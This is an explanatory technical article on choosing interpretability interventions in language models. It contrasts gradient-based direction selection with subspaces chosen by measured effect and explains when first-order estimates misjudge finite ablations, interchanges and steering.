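# Choosing interpretability interventions: gradient directions versus low-rank subspaces selected by their measured effect

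## What is chosen when researchers intervene on a direction or subspace?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change some of the numbers a language model has computed partway through its run, let it finish, and measure how much the output changes. Changing all the numbers at once reveals little about which of them matter, so researchers usually change a small part, often a single direction in the space of those numbers or a subspace of a few dimensions. Some choose that part using the gradient, which predicts the effect of a very small change. Others make full-sized changes and keep the subspace with the largest measured effect. The two methods can pick different parts of the same network. This matters in practice because engineers use directions found this way to steer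 and edit models.

### States and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it holds a vector of numbers, the state. Current language models are nearly all transformers, and in a transformer every layer adds its output to a running state called the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer as

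x_next = x + A(x) + M(x + A(x))

where A is the attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and M is the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.)

This picture of the residual stream goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it. They also pointed out that its individual coordinates have no special status. If the whole space is rotated, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model behaves exactly as before. So there is no particular reason for the 17th coordinate to mean anything, and it is more natural to look for a direction, meaning a unit vector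 that may mix all the coordinates.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch describe the hypothesis as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. They add that if it holds, researchers might control a model through those directions. One direction may not be enough, though. *Talking Heads* describes language models whose early layers write features into low-rank subspaces that later layers read out, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2. For sentiment, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a single direction may not capture the whole representation.

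The running example in this section is sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, generated short movie reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Replacing *incredible* and *enjoyed* with *horrible* and *hated* changes the likely next word from something like "great" to something like "terrible". The happy review is the base input, and the unhappy one is the source input. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ran reviews of this kind through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model whose states have 896 numbers each. The problem is to find the direction, or the few directions, in this 896-dimensional space that carry the review's sentiment to the answer.

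### Three ways to change a state

Let h be the state at one layer and position while the model runs on the base input. Let P be a matrix with k columns, each a unit vector, all at right angles to one another. The columns span a subspace of rank k. Multiplying Pᵀh gives k coordinates, one for how far h extends along each column, and PPᵀh turns those coordinates back into a full-length vector: the part of h that lies in the subspace. When k = 1, P is just a direction d, and that part is (dᵀh)d. The interventions are then:

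- Ablation replaces h by h − PPᵀh.
- Steering replaces h by h + αd, for a strength α that the researcher sets.
- Interchange (or subspace patching) replaces h by h + PPᵀ(h_source − h), where h_source is the state at the same place in the run on the source input.

A two-dimensional example shows how ablation, interchange and steering differ. Suppose the base state is h = (2, 1), the source state is h_source = (1, −2) and the direction is d = (0.6, 0.8). Along d, the base state has the value 2 and the source state has the value −1. Ablation subtracts 2d to give (0.8, −0.6), whose value along d is 0. Interchange subtracts 3d to give (0.2, −1.4), which has the source's value along d but is otherwise the same as the base state. Steering with α = −3 would give the same result, but the researcher chooses α, whereas the source run determines the size of the change in an interchange.

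Researchers ablate to test whether a behaviour depends on a subspace. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction while a model classified sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real one-sentence movie reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Nearly half of that loss came from the commas alone, where the model had stored a kind of running summary. (Zero is not the only value one can ablate to. Many researchers put in the average over a dataset instead.)

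Steering tests whether pushing the state along a direction is enough to produce the behaviour. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to test sufficiency and ablation as complementary evidence of necessity. It also steers with several directions at once, each with its own strength. In the movie example, Tigges and colleagues started from a glowing review and added larger and larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The model's continuations became steadily more hostile while staying mostly coherent. The researchers were still wary of the technique, because a large enough α produces states that ordinary text would not.

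Interchange tests whether a subspace carries the information that distinguishes two inputs. If swapping one direction's value from the unhappy review into the happy one makes the model answer "terrible", that is some evidence that the direction carries sentiment. The limiting case is whole-state patching, which replaces all of h with h_source. It requires no choosing or learning of P, so the result depends only on what the network computed at that site. Patching one site may not reproduce the full effect of changing the review. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, the two reviews differ in an adjective and a verb, and patching either word's state at layer 2 moved the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word's state still came from the base run.

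In ablation and interchange, the researcher chooses a subspace, because both formulas depend on P only through PPᵀ, which stays the same if one flips a column's sign or rotates the columns within their span. Steering depends on the vector itself, so the researcher also chooses a sign and length.

### The score, the effect and the slope

To compare choices, researchers need a number for the answer. A common one is the difference between two answers' log probabilities:

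F = log P("terrible") − log P("great")

For single-token answers, this equals the difference between the model's two logits (raw output scores), because the normalising constant cancels. For longer answers, such as the labels REFUSE and COMPLY when they span several tokens, *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) sums the log probabilities of each label's tokens before taking the difference.

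The measured effect of an intervention is F after it minus F before it, with both values taken from actual runs. Suppose that on the happy review the model gives "great" a probability of 0.20 and "terrible" 0.02, so F is about −2.3 (in natural logarithms). If the patched run gives 0.05 and 0.10, F rises to about 0.7, and the measured effect is 3.0. Researchers average such effects over many pairs of inputs and often divide by the change in F from swapping the whole input, so 100% means the intervention changed F as much as the full swap did. Unlike a count of flipped answers, this continuous score also reflects movement that stops short of a flip or continues past one.

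The gradient of F at h is the slope of this score. It is a vector g with as many entries as h, and each entry gives the rate at which F rises as the corresponding number in the state increases. For a small change δ,

F(h + δ) − F(h) ≈ gᵀδ

The right-hand side is the first-order estimate. For instance, steering by αd should change F by about α(gᵀd). One backward pass yields g, and each direction's estimate then takes a single dot product. Measuring effects takes far more compute. As Zhang and colleagues note, each intervention normally needs its own forward pass, so the compute grows in proportion to the number of candidates. With 896 dimensions, there are infinitely many directions to try at every layer and position.

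### Where P comes from

Rules for choosing P differ in what they take as input: the slope of the score, the measured effect, or only the states.

A gradient criterion ranks candidates by a first-order estimate of the intervention's effect, without running the intervention. For the reviews, one could compute the gradient g on each input, combine it with the change the intervention would make, and keep the directions with the largest average estimates. Attribution patching makes this estimate for interchanges by multiplying the gradient by the difference between source and base states.

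Effect-maximising selection runs the intervention at full size during the search. A program starts from some P, interchanges it on pairs of reviews, records how strongly the patched model favours "terrible", adjusts P to increase that, and repeats. The best-known method of this kind, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains P so that the patched model gives the source input's answer. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to steering, with a single supervised vector that is added to the state at every token and trained to raise the probability of the desired responses.

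State-only rules use neither F nor its gradient. The simplest is the difference of means,

d ∝ (mean state on positive reviews) − (mean state on negative reviews)

where the proportionality sign stands for rescaling to unit length. A linear probe is a classifier, usually a logistic regression 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵀh)), which researchers train to tell positive reviews from negative ones by their states; w, rescaled, is the direction. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the states vary most. That picks out sentiment in a templated dataset where little else varies, but on messier text the largest variation could easily be about something else.

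Principal component analysis extends to rank k by keeping the top k components instead of only the first. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* does this with paired differences. For each matched pair, it subtracts one last-token state from the other, then centres the differences and takes their leading components. Centring subtracts the average difference between the two classes, which is the difference of means, so the components describe how pairs deviate from the shared shift and may leave out the shift itself. Wang and colleagues compare this with an uncentred decomposition, which keeps the shift.

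On the movie template, the state-only rules give nearly the same direction. In the first layer of GPT2-small, Tigges and colleagues found that the difference of means had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the probe direction and 0.95 with the first principal component (1 would mean identical directions, and a random direction scored about 0.01). In a larger model, pythia-1.4b, interchanging activations along the directions from these rules moved the answer on template reviews by 63% to 74% of the full amount, compared with 0.4% for a random direction. On real reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the effect fell to 18% to 31%.

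So a rule that never involves the output can still find a direction that moves it. Nothing guarantees that it will, however. Zhang and colleagues make the general point about probes: high accuracy shows that a researcher can decode a property from the state, which is different from the model using it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, turn this into a proof. Collect the states from some set of inputs, with x₁ one of them, and let ζ be a vector at right angles to every difference between those states. Now compare the score F with

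F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁)

The added term is zero on every collected state, so the two scores produce identical data, and any statistic of that data is the same for both. But the effect of steering by αd under F_ζ differs from its effect under the original score by α(ζᵀd). Unless d is an exact linear combination of differences between the collected states, we can choose ζ to give the effect any value, positive or negative. A difference of means computed from the same states is such a combination, so this particular argument does not apply to it.

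Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that this problem occurs in practice. They studied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a dictionary of thousands. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at probability 0.349. Ablating the dictionary direction that a state-and-output statistic ranked first barely changed that probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter of the size. Guo and colleagues picked this example after their main analyses, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. The aggregate results are better evidence. Across four pairings of a model with an autoencoder, gradients correctly predicted the sign of the change for 91% to 97% of ablations with a nonzero effect, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear regression of the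 output on the states. Part of that gap arises because the regression used only the final token's state, while the ablation changed the state at nearly every position.

### "Finite" and "gradient-based"

Papers on this subject often use "finite intervention" to mean a full-size change, such as an ablation that removes the whole component along d, rather than the vanishingly small change for which the first-order estimate is exact. "Finite" does not refer to the number of dimensions or steps.

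"Gradient-based" is more ambiguous, because it covers two different procedures. Attribution patching uses the gradient to predict what an intervention would do, so its selection criterion is the gradient. DAS and the supervised steering vector use gradient descent only as a search method to optimise the model's output with the intervention in place, so they belong with effect-maximising selection. *The GRADIEND Python Package* (2026) uses the term in a third sense, for learning feature directions from contrasting gradient signals, which then guide permanent changes to a model's weights.

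Published taxonomies also group these methods by different criteria. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, group linear probes with trained steering vectors because both involve optimisation, although the probe's training does not involve the model's output. Tanyel and Ayvaz classify methods by the role of the intervention's effect in the objective. They therefore group the gradient at the model's last state with the difference of means, because neither requires running the intervention.

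Some methods first select what to intervene on and then work out how to change it. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) ranks individual neurons by a first-order, gradient-based estimate of their effect and keeps the n with the largest estimates. It then changes the values of those neurons, recomputes the gradient at the new values, takes another step, and repeats, so the later estimates describe the network with the earlier changes already applied.

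## How does a gradient point to a direction?

The gradient of the score, rescaled to unit length, is a direction and the obvious first candidate for an intervention. It is the right choice for steering, at least to first order, but usually not for ablation or interchange, because the size of those changes depends on the state as well as the direction.

### One gradient, different best directions

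Let w be the gradient of the score F at the state h, and let d be a unit vector. The first-order effect of steering by αd is then α(wᵀd). The dot product wᵀd equals ‖w‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and d, and the cosine is largest when the angle is zero. So the best direction for steering is the direction of w, which gives a first-order effect of α‖w‖. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) states that the gradient is the steepest direction among pushes of equal Euclidean length. If length is measured differently, the best direction changes.

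Ablation subtracts (dᵀh)d, so to first order the score falls by

(wᵀd)(dᵀh)

The first factor is how steeply the score rises along d, and the second is how far the state extends along d. A direction needs both. Choosing d along w makes the first factor as large as possible, and choosing it along h does the same for the second. Let θ be the angle between w and h, and let d lie between them, at angle φ from h. Then the product is

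‖w‖‖h‖ cos(θ − φ) cos φ = ½‖w‖‖h‖ (cos θ + cos(2φ − θ))

which peaks at φ = θ/2. The best direction therefore bisects w and h, and ablating along it lowers the score by ½(wᵀh + ‖w‖‖h‖). (Tilting d out of the plane of w and h only shrinks both factors.)

Take h = (4, 3) and let the score be wᵀh with w = (0, 1), so the score is the second coordinate of h, which is 3. Because this score is linear, the first-order estimates are exact. The unit vector along h is (0.8, 0.6), and the unit vector that bisects the angle between h and w is (1, 2)/√5, or about (0.45, 0.89).

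| Direction d | Rise in score from steering by d | Fall in score from ablating d |
|---|---|---|
| along w: (0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| along h: (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 3 |
| bisector: (1, 2)/√5 | 0.89 | 4 |
| at right angles to the bisector: (2, −1)/√5 | −0.45 | −1 |

Ablating along w subtracts (0, 3) and leaves (4, 0), with a score of 0. Ablating along h subtracts the entire state, which also leaves a score of 0. Ablating along the bisector subtracts (2, 4) and leaves (2, −1), with a score of −1. This lowers the score by 4, while setting the whole state to zero lowers it by only 3.

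The state is the sum of (2, 4), which contributes 4 to the score, and (2, −1), which contributes −1. Ablating along the bisector removes the first part and leaves the second, so the score falls from 3 to −1.

Interchange works the same way, except that the change of state is Δ = h_source − h. Replacing the component of h along d with the source's component adds (dᵀΔ)d to h and changes the score by (wᵀd)(dᵀΔ). The direction that raises the score most bisects the angle between w and Δ, and the increase is ½(wᵀΔ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖). Ablation is the special case in which the source state is zero, so Δ = −h.

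If d points along w or along Δ, the formula reduces to wᵀΔ, the first-order effect of replacing the whole state, which is why 3 appears twice in the table. If w and Δ are at right angles, replacing the whole state has no first-order effect, but swapping along the direction halfway between them still moves the score by ½‖w‖‖Δ‖.

### Many pairs and several dimensions

In practice one direction has to serve a whole set of inputs. For steering, the average effect is αE[w]ᵀd, where E stands for the average over inputs, so the best direction is the mean gradient. For interchange, the average effect over pairs is

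E[(wᵀd)(dᵀΔ)] = dᵀE[wΔᵀ]d

Here wΔᵀ is the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢΔⱼ. Only the symmetric part of a matrix affects an expression of this form, so Tanyel and Ayvaz work with

M = sym E[wΔᵀ], where sym A = ½(A + Aᵀ)

They take each w at the midpoint between the base and source states, which makes the estimate for whole-state patching more accurate. To first order, dᵀMd is the mean effect of an interchange along d. Since M is symmetric, its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D are real, where D is the number of dimensions. The value of dᵀMd ranges from λ_D to λ₁, and it reaches λ₁ when d is the top eigenvector.

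The selection procedure is therefore to collect w and Δ for every pair, compute M, and keep its leading eigenvectors. This requires neither running interchanges nor building the full matrix, because M sends every vector into the span of the collected gradients and state changes. With 100 pairs, the eigenvalue problem has at most 200 dimensions, however large the state is. To swap the same direction at several token positions, one sums wΔᵀ over those positions before averaging.

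For the example with h = (4, 3), putting h in the place of Δ gives

M = [0 2; 2 3]

(rows separated by the semicolon). Its eigenvalues are 4 and −1, the effects of ablating along the bisector and perpendicular to it. They add up to 3, which is also the sum of the diagonal entries, or *trace*.

The mean first-order effect of a rank-k interchange is tr(PᵀMP), the sum of dᵀMd over the columns d of P. By a theorem of Ky Fan, this sum is at most λ₁ + … + λₖ when the columns are orthonormal, and the top k eigenvectors attain this maximum. Its minimum is the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues. So one can bound the mean first-order effect of any rank-k interchange at that site before training anything.

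When k = D, the interchange replaces the whole state, and the sum is the trace, tr M = E[wᵀΔ]. Attribution patching computes this, though usually with the gradient at the base state instead of the midpoint. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that attribution patching estimates the effect of whole-state patching. So it can rank layers and positions, but a researcher who wants to rank directions within one state needs M, or at least the separate factors wᵀd and dᵀΔ.

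Part of the state can have a larger effect than the whole exactly when the eigenvalues left out add up to less than zero. With a single pair, M has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(wᵀΔ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖) and ½(wᵀΔ − ‖w‖‖Δ‖). The second is negative unless w and Δ point the same way, so a part can almost always have a larger effect than the whole. When M is averaged over several pairs, every single direction can instead have a smaller effect than the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz give the example of two pairs, one with w = Δ = (1, 0) and the other with w = Δ = (0, 1). Whole-state patching moves the score by 1 on each, but M is half the identity matrix, so every single direction has a mean effect of ½ and getting the whole effect takes two dimensions.

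When all pairs share one gradient direction, the ceiling depends on a single angle. With θ the angle between that direction and the mean change of state (weighted by the size of each pair's gradient), and θ below 90°,

λ₁ / tr M = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

In the two-dimensional example, cos θ is 3/5 and the ratio is 4/3. Real networks have much wider angles. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median of 79.7° in the last state before the output, on tasks with two possible answers, and at that angle the formula gives about 3.3. For the movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, M's eigenvalues at that state range from −2.38 to 3.40 times the effect of swapping the entire review, and an actual interchange along the top eigenvector had 3.24 times that effect. Most of the change in the state from a happy review to an unhappy one is perpendicular to the direction the output depends on, so a direction between the two can have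 a much larger effect than the full swap.

### Sensitivity without a sign: active subspaces

The mean gradient has a weakness. Suppose the score rises along d on half of the inputs and falls just as steeply on the other half. The average slope along d is zero, although the direction matters on every input. Squaring the slopes before averaging prevents the cancellation:

E[(wᵀd)²] = dᵀCd, where C = E[wwᵀ]

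The top eigenvector of C is the direction with the largest mean squared slope, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope along its eigenvector.

This matrix comes from numerical analysis, where the inputs are the parameters of a computationally intensive simulation and the aim is to vary only the few combinations that matter. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (Constantine and Gleich, 2014) defines the active subspace as the span of the eigenvectors of C with large eigenvalues. *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) traces the term to Russi's 2010 doctoral thesis. Engineers still use the method, for instance in *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics* (2026), which describes C as the uncentred covariance matrix of the gradient. The procedure is therefore principal component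 analysis of the gradients without first subtracting their mean.

Estimating the leading eigenvectors does not take many gradients. *Dimension reduction in MHD power generation models* (2016), which applies the method to generators driven by a conducting fluid, gives a rule of thumb of α·k·log m samples for the first k eigenvectors in m dimensions, with α between 2 and 10. For four eigenvectors of an 896-dimensional state, this means between 54 and 272 inputs, with one backward pass each. The usual advice is then to cut off the subspace at the largest gap between successive eigenvalues, though there may be no gap. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) points out that not every function has an active subspace. For example, F(h) = ½‖h‖² has none when states are spread evenly in all directions, because the gradient is h itself, which makes C a multiple of the identity matrix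 with all eigenvalues equal.

Gao and colleagues applied essentially this method to four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A stood for *taboo*, B for *normal* and C for *expected*. When they reassigned the letters, a vector meant to push towards *expected* raised the letter C more than whichever letter now stood for *expected*. To find which part of the vector caused this, they computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits just before the answer, for each training prompt. They rescaled these gradients to unit length, stacked them as the rows of a matrix G and took its singular value decomposition. The right singular vectors of G are the eigenvectors of GᵀG, which equals the matrix C up to a constant factor. They kept 2, 4, 8 or 16 of these vectors, choosing the smallest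 number that captured at least 90% of the squared length of the gradients on separate validation prompts.

The part of the steering vector inside this subspace had 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of its effect on the letters. This is partly expected, because to first order any component at right angles to all the gradients has no effect, so the part inside the subspace should keep nearly the whole effect however short it is. The experiment showed that this also held for a full-size push about three quarters of the way through the network. A random 16-dimensional subspace of a state with several thousand dimensions would contain less than 1% of the squared length, so the steering vector was much more aligned with the directions that affect the letters than chance would predict.

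Unlike M, C contains no information about Δ or about the part of h that an ablation would remove. The score may be extremely sensitive to a direction along which h has almost no component on ordinary inputs. Steering along that direction would have a large effect, but ablating it would remove almost nothing from h.

### The Jacobian between two layers

Both M and C require a score. Without one, we can still look for the directions at one layer that most change the state at a later layer. The Jacobian J is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the later state changes as the j-th number of the earlier state increases. A small push v at the earlier layer moves the later state by about Jv. The unit vector v that makes Jv longest is the top right singular vector of J, or equivalently the top eigenvector of JᵀJ, because ‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv.

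JᵀJ is closely related to C. Row i of J is the gradient of coordinate i of the later state, with that coordinate playing the role of the score. JᵀJ is therefore a sum of terms wwᵀ, one for each later coordinate instead of one for each input.

Building J row by row takes a backward pass per row, or 896 passes for one layer pair and one prompt in Qwen2.5-0.5B. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) does compute a full 1024 × 1024 Jacobian for a model of small face images, but for the much larger image generator Stable Diffusion it switches to power iteration, which never forms the matrix. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, use a block version on language models to find k directions at once. The algorithm goes as follows:

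1. Run the model on a prompt. Fill a matrix V of k columns with random numbers, and make the columns orthonormal.
2. For each column v, compute Jv. Automatic differentiation can do this, or one can push the earlier state by +εv and by −εv, subtract the two resulting later states and divide by 2ε.
3. Backpropagate from the later layer, using Jv as the incoming gradient. The vector that arrives at the earlier layer is Jᵀ(Jv).
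4. Replace the columns of V by these vectors, make them orthonormal again, and go back to step 2.
5. After a few rounds, find the eigenvectors of the small k × k matrix VᵀJᵀJV and use them to rotate V, which separates the individual singular vectors. The square roots of the eigenvalues are the singular values.

To see why this converges, write the starting vector as a mixture of the singular vectors. Multiplying by JᵀJ scales each ingredient by its squared singular value σ², so the ingredient with the largest σ gains on the others in every round. If σ₁ is twice σ₂, the second ingredient shrinks relative to the first by a factor of 4 per round, and by a factor of 1,024 in five rounds. If σ₁ is only 10% larger, five rounds shrink it by a factor of just 2.6, and the program returns a blend of the two. (With k columns, a close race between the first two does little harm as long as both are well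 ahead of number k + 1, because step 5 then separates them.)

So a handful of rounds is enough only if a few singular values dominate, and there is some evidence that they do. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that a small number of singular directions dominate each layer's Jacobian in Gemma-2-2B, and that the profile of singular values is similar across samples. A similar profile does not guarantee similar directions, so the paper's alignment scores for the leading subspaces of different Jacobians are also relevant. These are about 0.8 in early and late layers but lower in the middle layers.

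Ayyub and Strand estimate that each pair of layers takes roughly 15 forward passes. That is about five rounds of three passes each, and each pass takes more compute than an ordinary one because it processes all k columns as one batch. A model with 28 layers has 378 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, so covering them all for one prompt would take around 5,700 passes. This was practical enough for Ayyub and Strand to map every pair in a model, and the vectors they found do steer the model. But the sign of each singular vector is arbitrary, so someone steering has to try both v and −v.

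A more basic drawback is that JᵀJ gives every coordinate of the later state equal weight, including coordinates that barely affect the output. *FishBack* (2026) replaces it with G = JᵀHJ (not the stack of gradients above), where H is the Fisher information of the output distribution, a matrix that measures how much small changes alter the next-token probabilities. This requires a decomposition that takes roughly 280 partial forward passes per case. The method then keeps J fixed over 30 steering steps and updates only the other quantities. Recomputing J at each step took about 30 times as much compute and was less accurate. A matrix like G can also be used to measure the length of a push. If one fixes δᵀGδ instead of the Euclidean length of δ, the direction that raises the score fastest becomes G⁻¹w instead of w (within the subspace where G is invertible). This favours pushes that disturb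 the output distribution as little as possible for the gain in score.

### What later layers read and what varies in the data

A gradient describes how the rest of the network responds to small changes in a state. It contains no information about which states occur, apart from the point where it is evaluated. Neuroscientists encountered the same distinction when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and interpreted the largest weights as showing where in the brain a signal was.

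Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use an example with two channels to show why that fails. The first channel records the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + n, and the second records only the disturbance, x₂ = n. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, s = x₁ − x₂, so the ideal weights are (1, −1). The second channel gets a weight of the same magnitude as the first, even though it contains no signal. Haufe et al. call (1, −1) the *filter*, which extracts the signal from the data, and (1, 0) the *pattern*, which describes how the signal appears in the data.

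Now let (s + n, n) be a state in a language model, with s the sentiment of a review and n something unrelated, and suppose that a later layer computes x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (1, −1), a filter. Changing the review from happy to unhappy moves the state along (1, 0), so with enough reviews the difference of means is the pattern. The two are 45° apart, and each intervention treats them differently:

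- Steering by one unit along the filter moves the later layer's result by 1.41, compared with 1 along the pattern. But it also changes x₂, and any other layer that takes n from there now gets the wrong value, which is a side effect.
- Ablating the filter leaves both coordinates equal to n + s/2. The later layer computes 0, as intended, but the state still carries sentiment, and a linear probe could pick it up with some noise.
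- Ablating the pattern leaves (0, n). The sentiment is gone, but the later layer now computes −n, so the unrelated quantity drives the result.

A linear probe may also miss information that remains after an ablation. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that projecting out a concept's direction in image models can leave information in the covariance of the states, where a quadratic reader recovers it.

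The mismatch can be worse than 45°. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have different means only on the first channel, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). It puts twice as much weight on the second channel, which has no information about the class, because this cancels noise from the first. The classifier's output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

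For a single filter w there is a simple conversion. The corresponding pattern is

a ∝ Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. In the two-channel case with independent s and n, this turns (1, −1) into a multiple of (1, 0), as it should. Filter and pattern coincide only if w is an eigenvector of Σ, for example when all the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues say that brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels, and there is little reason to expect it of the states of a language model. The conversion also inherits any mistake in the filter: it shows how the extracted quantity appears in the data, whether or not that was the quantity one had in mind.

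A linear probe's weight vector is also a filter, but the researcher fits it to the states, whereas the gradient is the filter that the later layers apply, at least near the state where it is computed. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) examines the use of a classifier's weights as a concept's direction inside a network. The weights accurately predict whether the concept is present but miss its direction. Replacing them with patterns improves both estimates of the model's sensitivity to the concept and corrections of unwanted shortcuts.

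The matrix M contains both w, which is a filter, and Δ, which is the change in state produced by changing the input. Its top eigenvector generally matches neither. Tanyel and Ayvaz work through the mirror image of the two-channel case, with w = (1, 1) and Δ = (1, 0). Whole-state patching, an interchange along w, and an interchange along Δ each have an effect of 1. An interchange along the bisector of w and Δ has an effect of 1.207 because it also moves the state 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the change of input does not affect.

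## When does a gradient misjudge an intervention of finite size?

The formulas that pick a direction from the gradient treat the score as a straight line near the current state. The Taylor expansion shows what they leave out:

F(h + δ) − F(h) = gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ + R

The first term is the first-order estimate, where g is the gradient, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The term ½δᵀHδ corrects for the change in slope between h and h + δ, and R collects the terms of third order and above. Halving δ halves the first term, quarters the second and cuts R to roughly an eighth, so for a small enough change only the first term matters. When steering, a researcher can keep α small, but in ablation and interchange the states fix the length of δ.

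### A score that has levelled off

Suppose the score is F = min(1, h₁) + 0.2h₂ and the state is h = (3, 1), so F is 1.2. The contribution of h₁ is capped at 1, so small changes to h₁ around 3 don't affect the score. The gradient is therefore (0, 0.2). To first order, removing h₁ (setting it to 0) should not change the score, and removing h₂ should lower it by 0.2. The estimate for h₂ is correct, but removing h₁ actually lowers the score by 1. A gradient criterion would keep h₂, although removing h₁ has five times the effect.

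Adding higher-order terms does not help here, because the score is flat around h₁ = 3 and every derivative with respect to h₁ is zero there. As h₁ is reduced from 3 to 0, the score stays constant until h₁ reaches 1, then falls steadily by a total of 1.

The same mistake affects the choice of a direction. To first order, the best direction to ablate bisects the gradient and the state.

| What the ablation removes | First-order estimate of the fall | Measured fall |
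|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| the component along (0.58, 0.81), the bisector | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| the component along (0.97, 0.26), the best direction | 0.16 | 1.21 |

The estimate for the bisector is exact. All the errors are in the estimates for directions that the gradient criterion rejects, so running the chosen ablation would not reveal them.

### Attention, cancellation and normalisation

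Transformers contain many functions that level off. An attention head computes a raw score for each earlier token from the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, and a softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With only two tokens, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between their scores. At s = 8, the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is about 0.0003. If patching the key changes s from 8 to −2, the weight drops to 0.12, a change of −0.88, but the first-order estimate is −0.003.

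Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that attribution patching misses important queries and keys in this way. One of the two repairs in their improved version, AtP*, is to recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key in place, then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the score with respect to them. In the example, this changes the estimate from −0.003 to −0.88. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

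The second repair deals with effects that nearly cancel. A neuron can affect the answer directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through its effect on later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the first-order estimate of the indirect effect is −1.00, an error of 11%, then the estimated total is zero.

AtP* therefore goes through the layers one at a time. It sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, recomputes the estimate for every component, and restores that layer before moving to the next. Then it averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a 24-layer model, zeroing the gradient through the layer that carries the indirect effect gives this neuron an estimate of 1.00, while every other round still gives zero. The average is 1/23, or about 0.04, because AtP* leaves out the round for the neuron's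 own layer, where its estimate is always zero. That is less than half the true effect, but it is enough to move the neuron up from the bottom of the ranking. The procedure takes 24 more backward passes, or about half as many with some reuse of intermediate results.

There is some evidence that this kind of cancellation occurs. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that this repair moved far up the ranking. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there was between two indirect effects.

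They tested AtP* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how many forward passes a researcher needs to find the most important components, including a real patch to check each candidate. False positives do little harm by this measure because the check exposes them, but an overlooked component never gets checked. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, such as patching random subsets of components, and AtP* found some components that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. For attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. The layer-dropping repair helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another.

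Both repairs still approximate most of the network linearly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from this approximation. For individual neurons, they compared the curvature of the activation function with the curvature of the final score as a function of the neuron's input. The final score's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with only the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They did not include AtP* in the comparison, so how much of the error it leaves is an open question.

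Normalisation layers could also cause a gradient to misjudge a finite intervention. If we ignore the step that subtracts the mean, these layers divide the state h by its standard deviation, so making h longer doesn't change their output, and the gradient has no component along h. The first-order estimate of the effect of replacing h with −h is therefore zero, even though the replacement reverses the normalised state.

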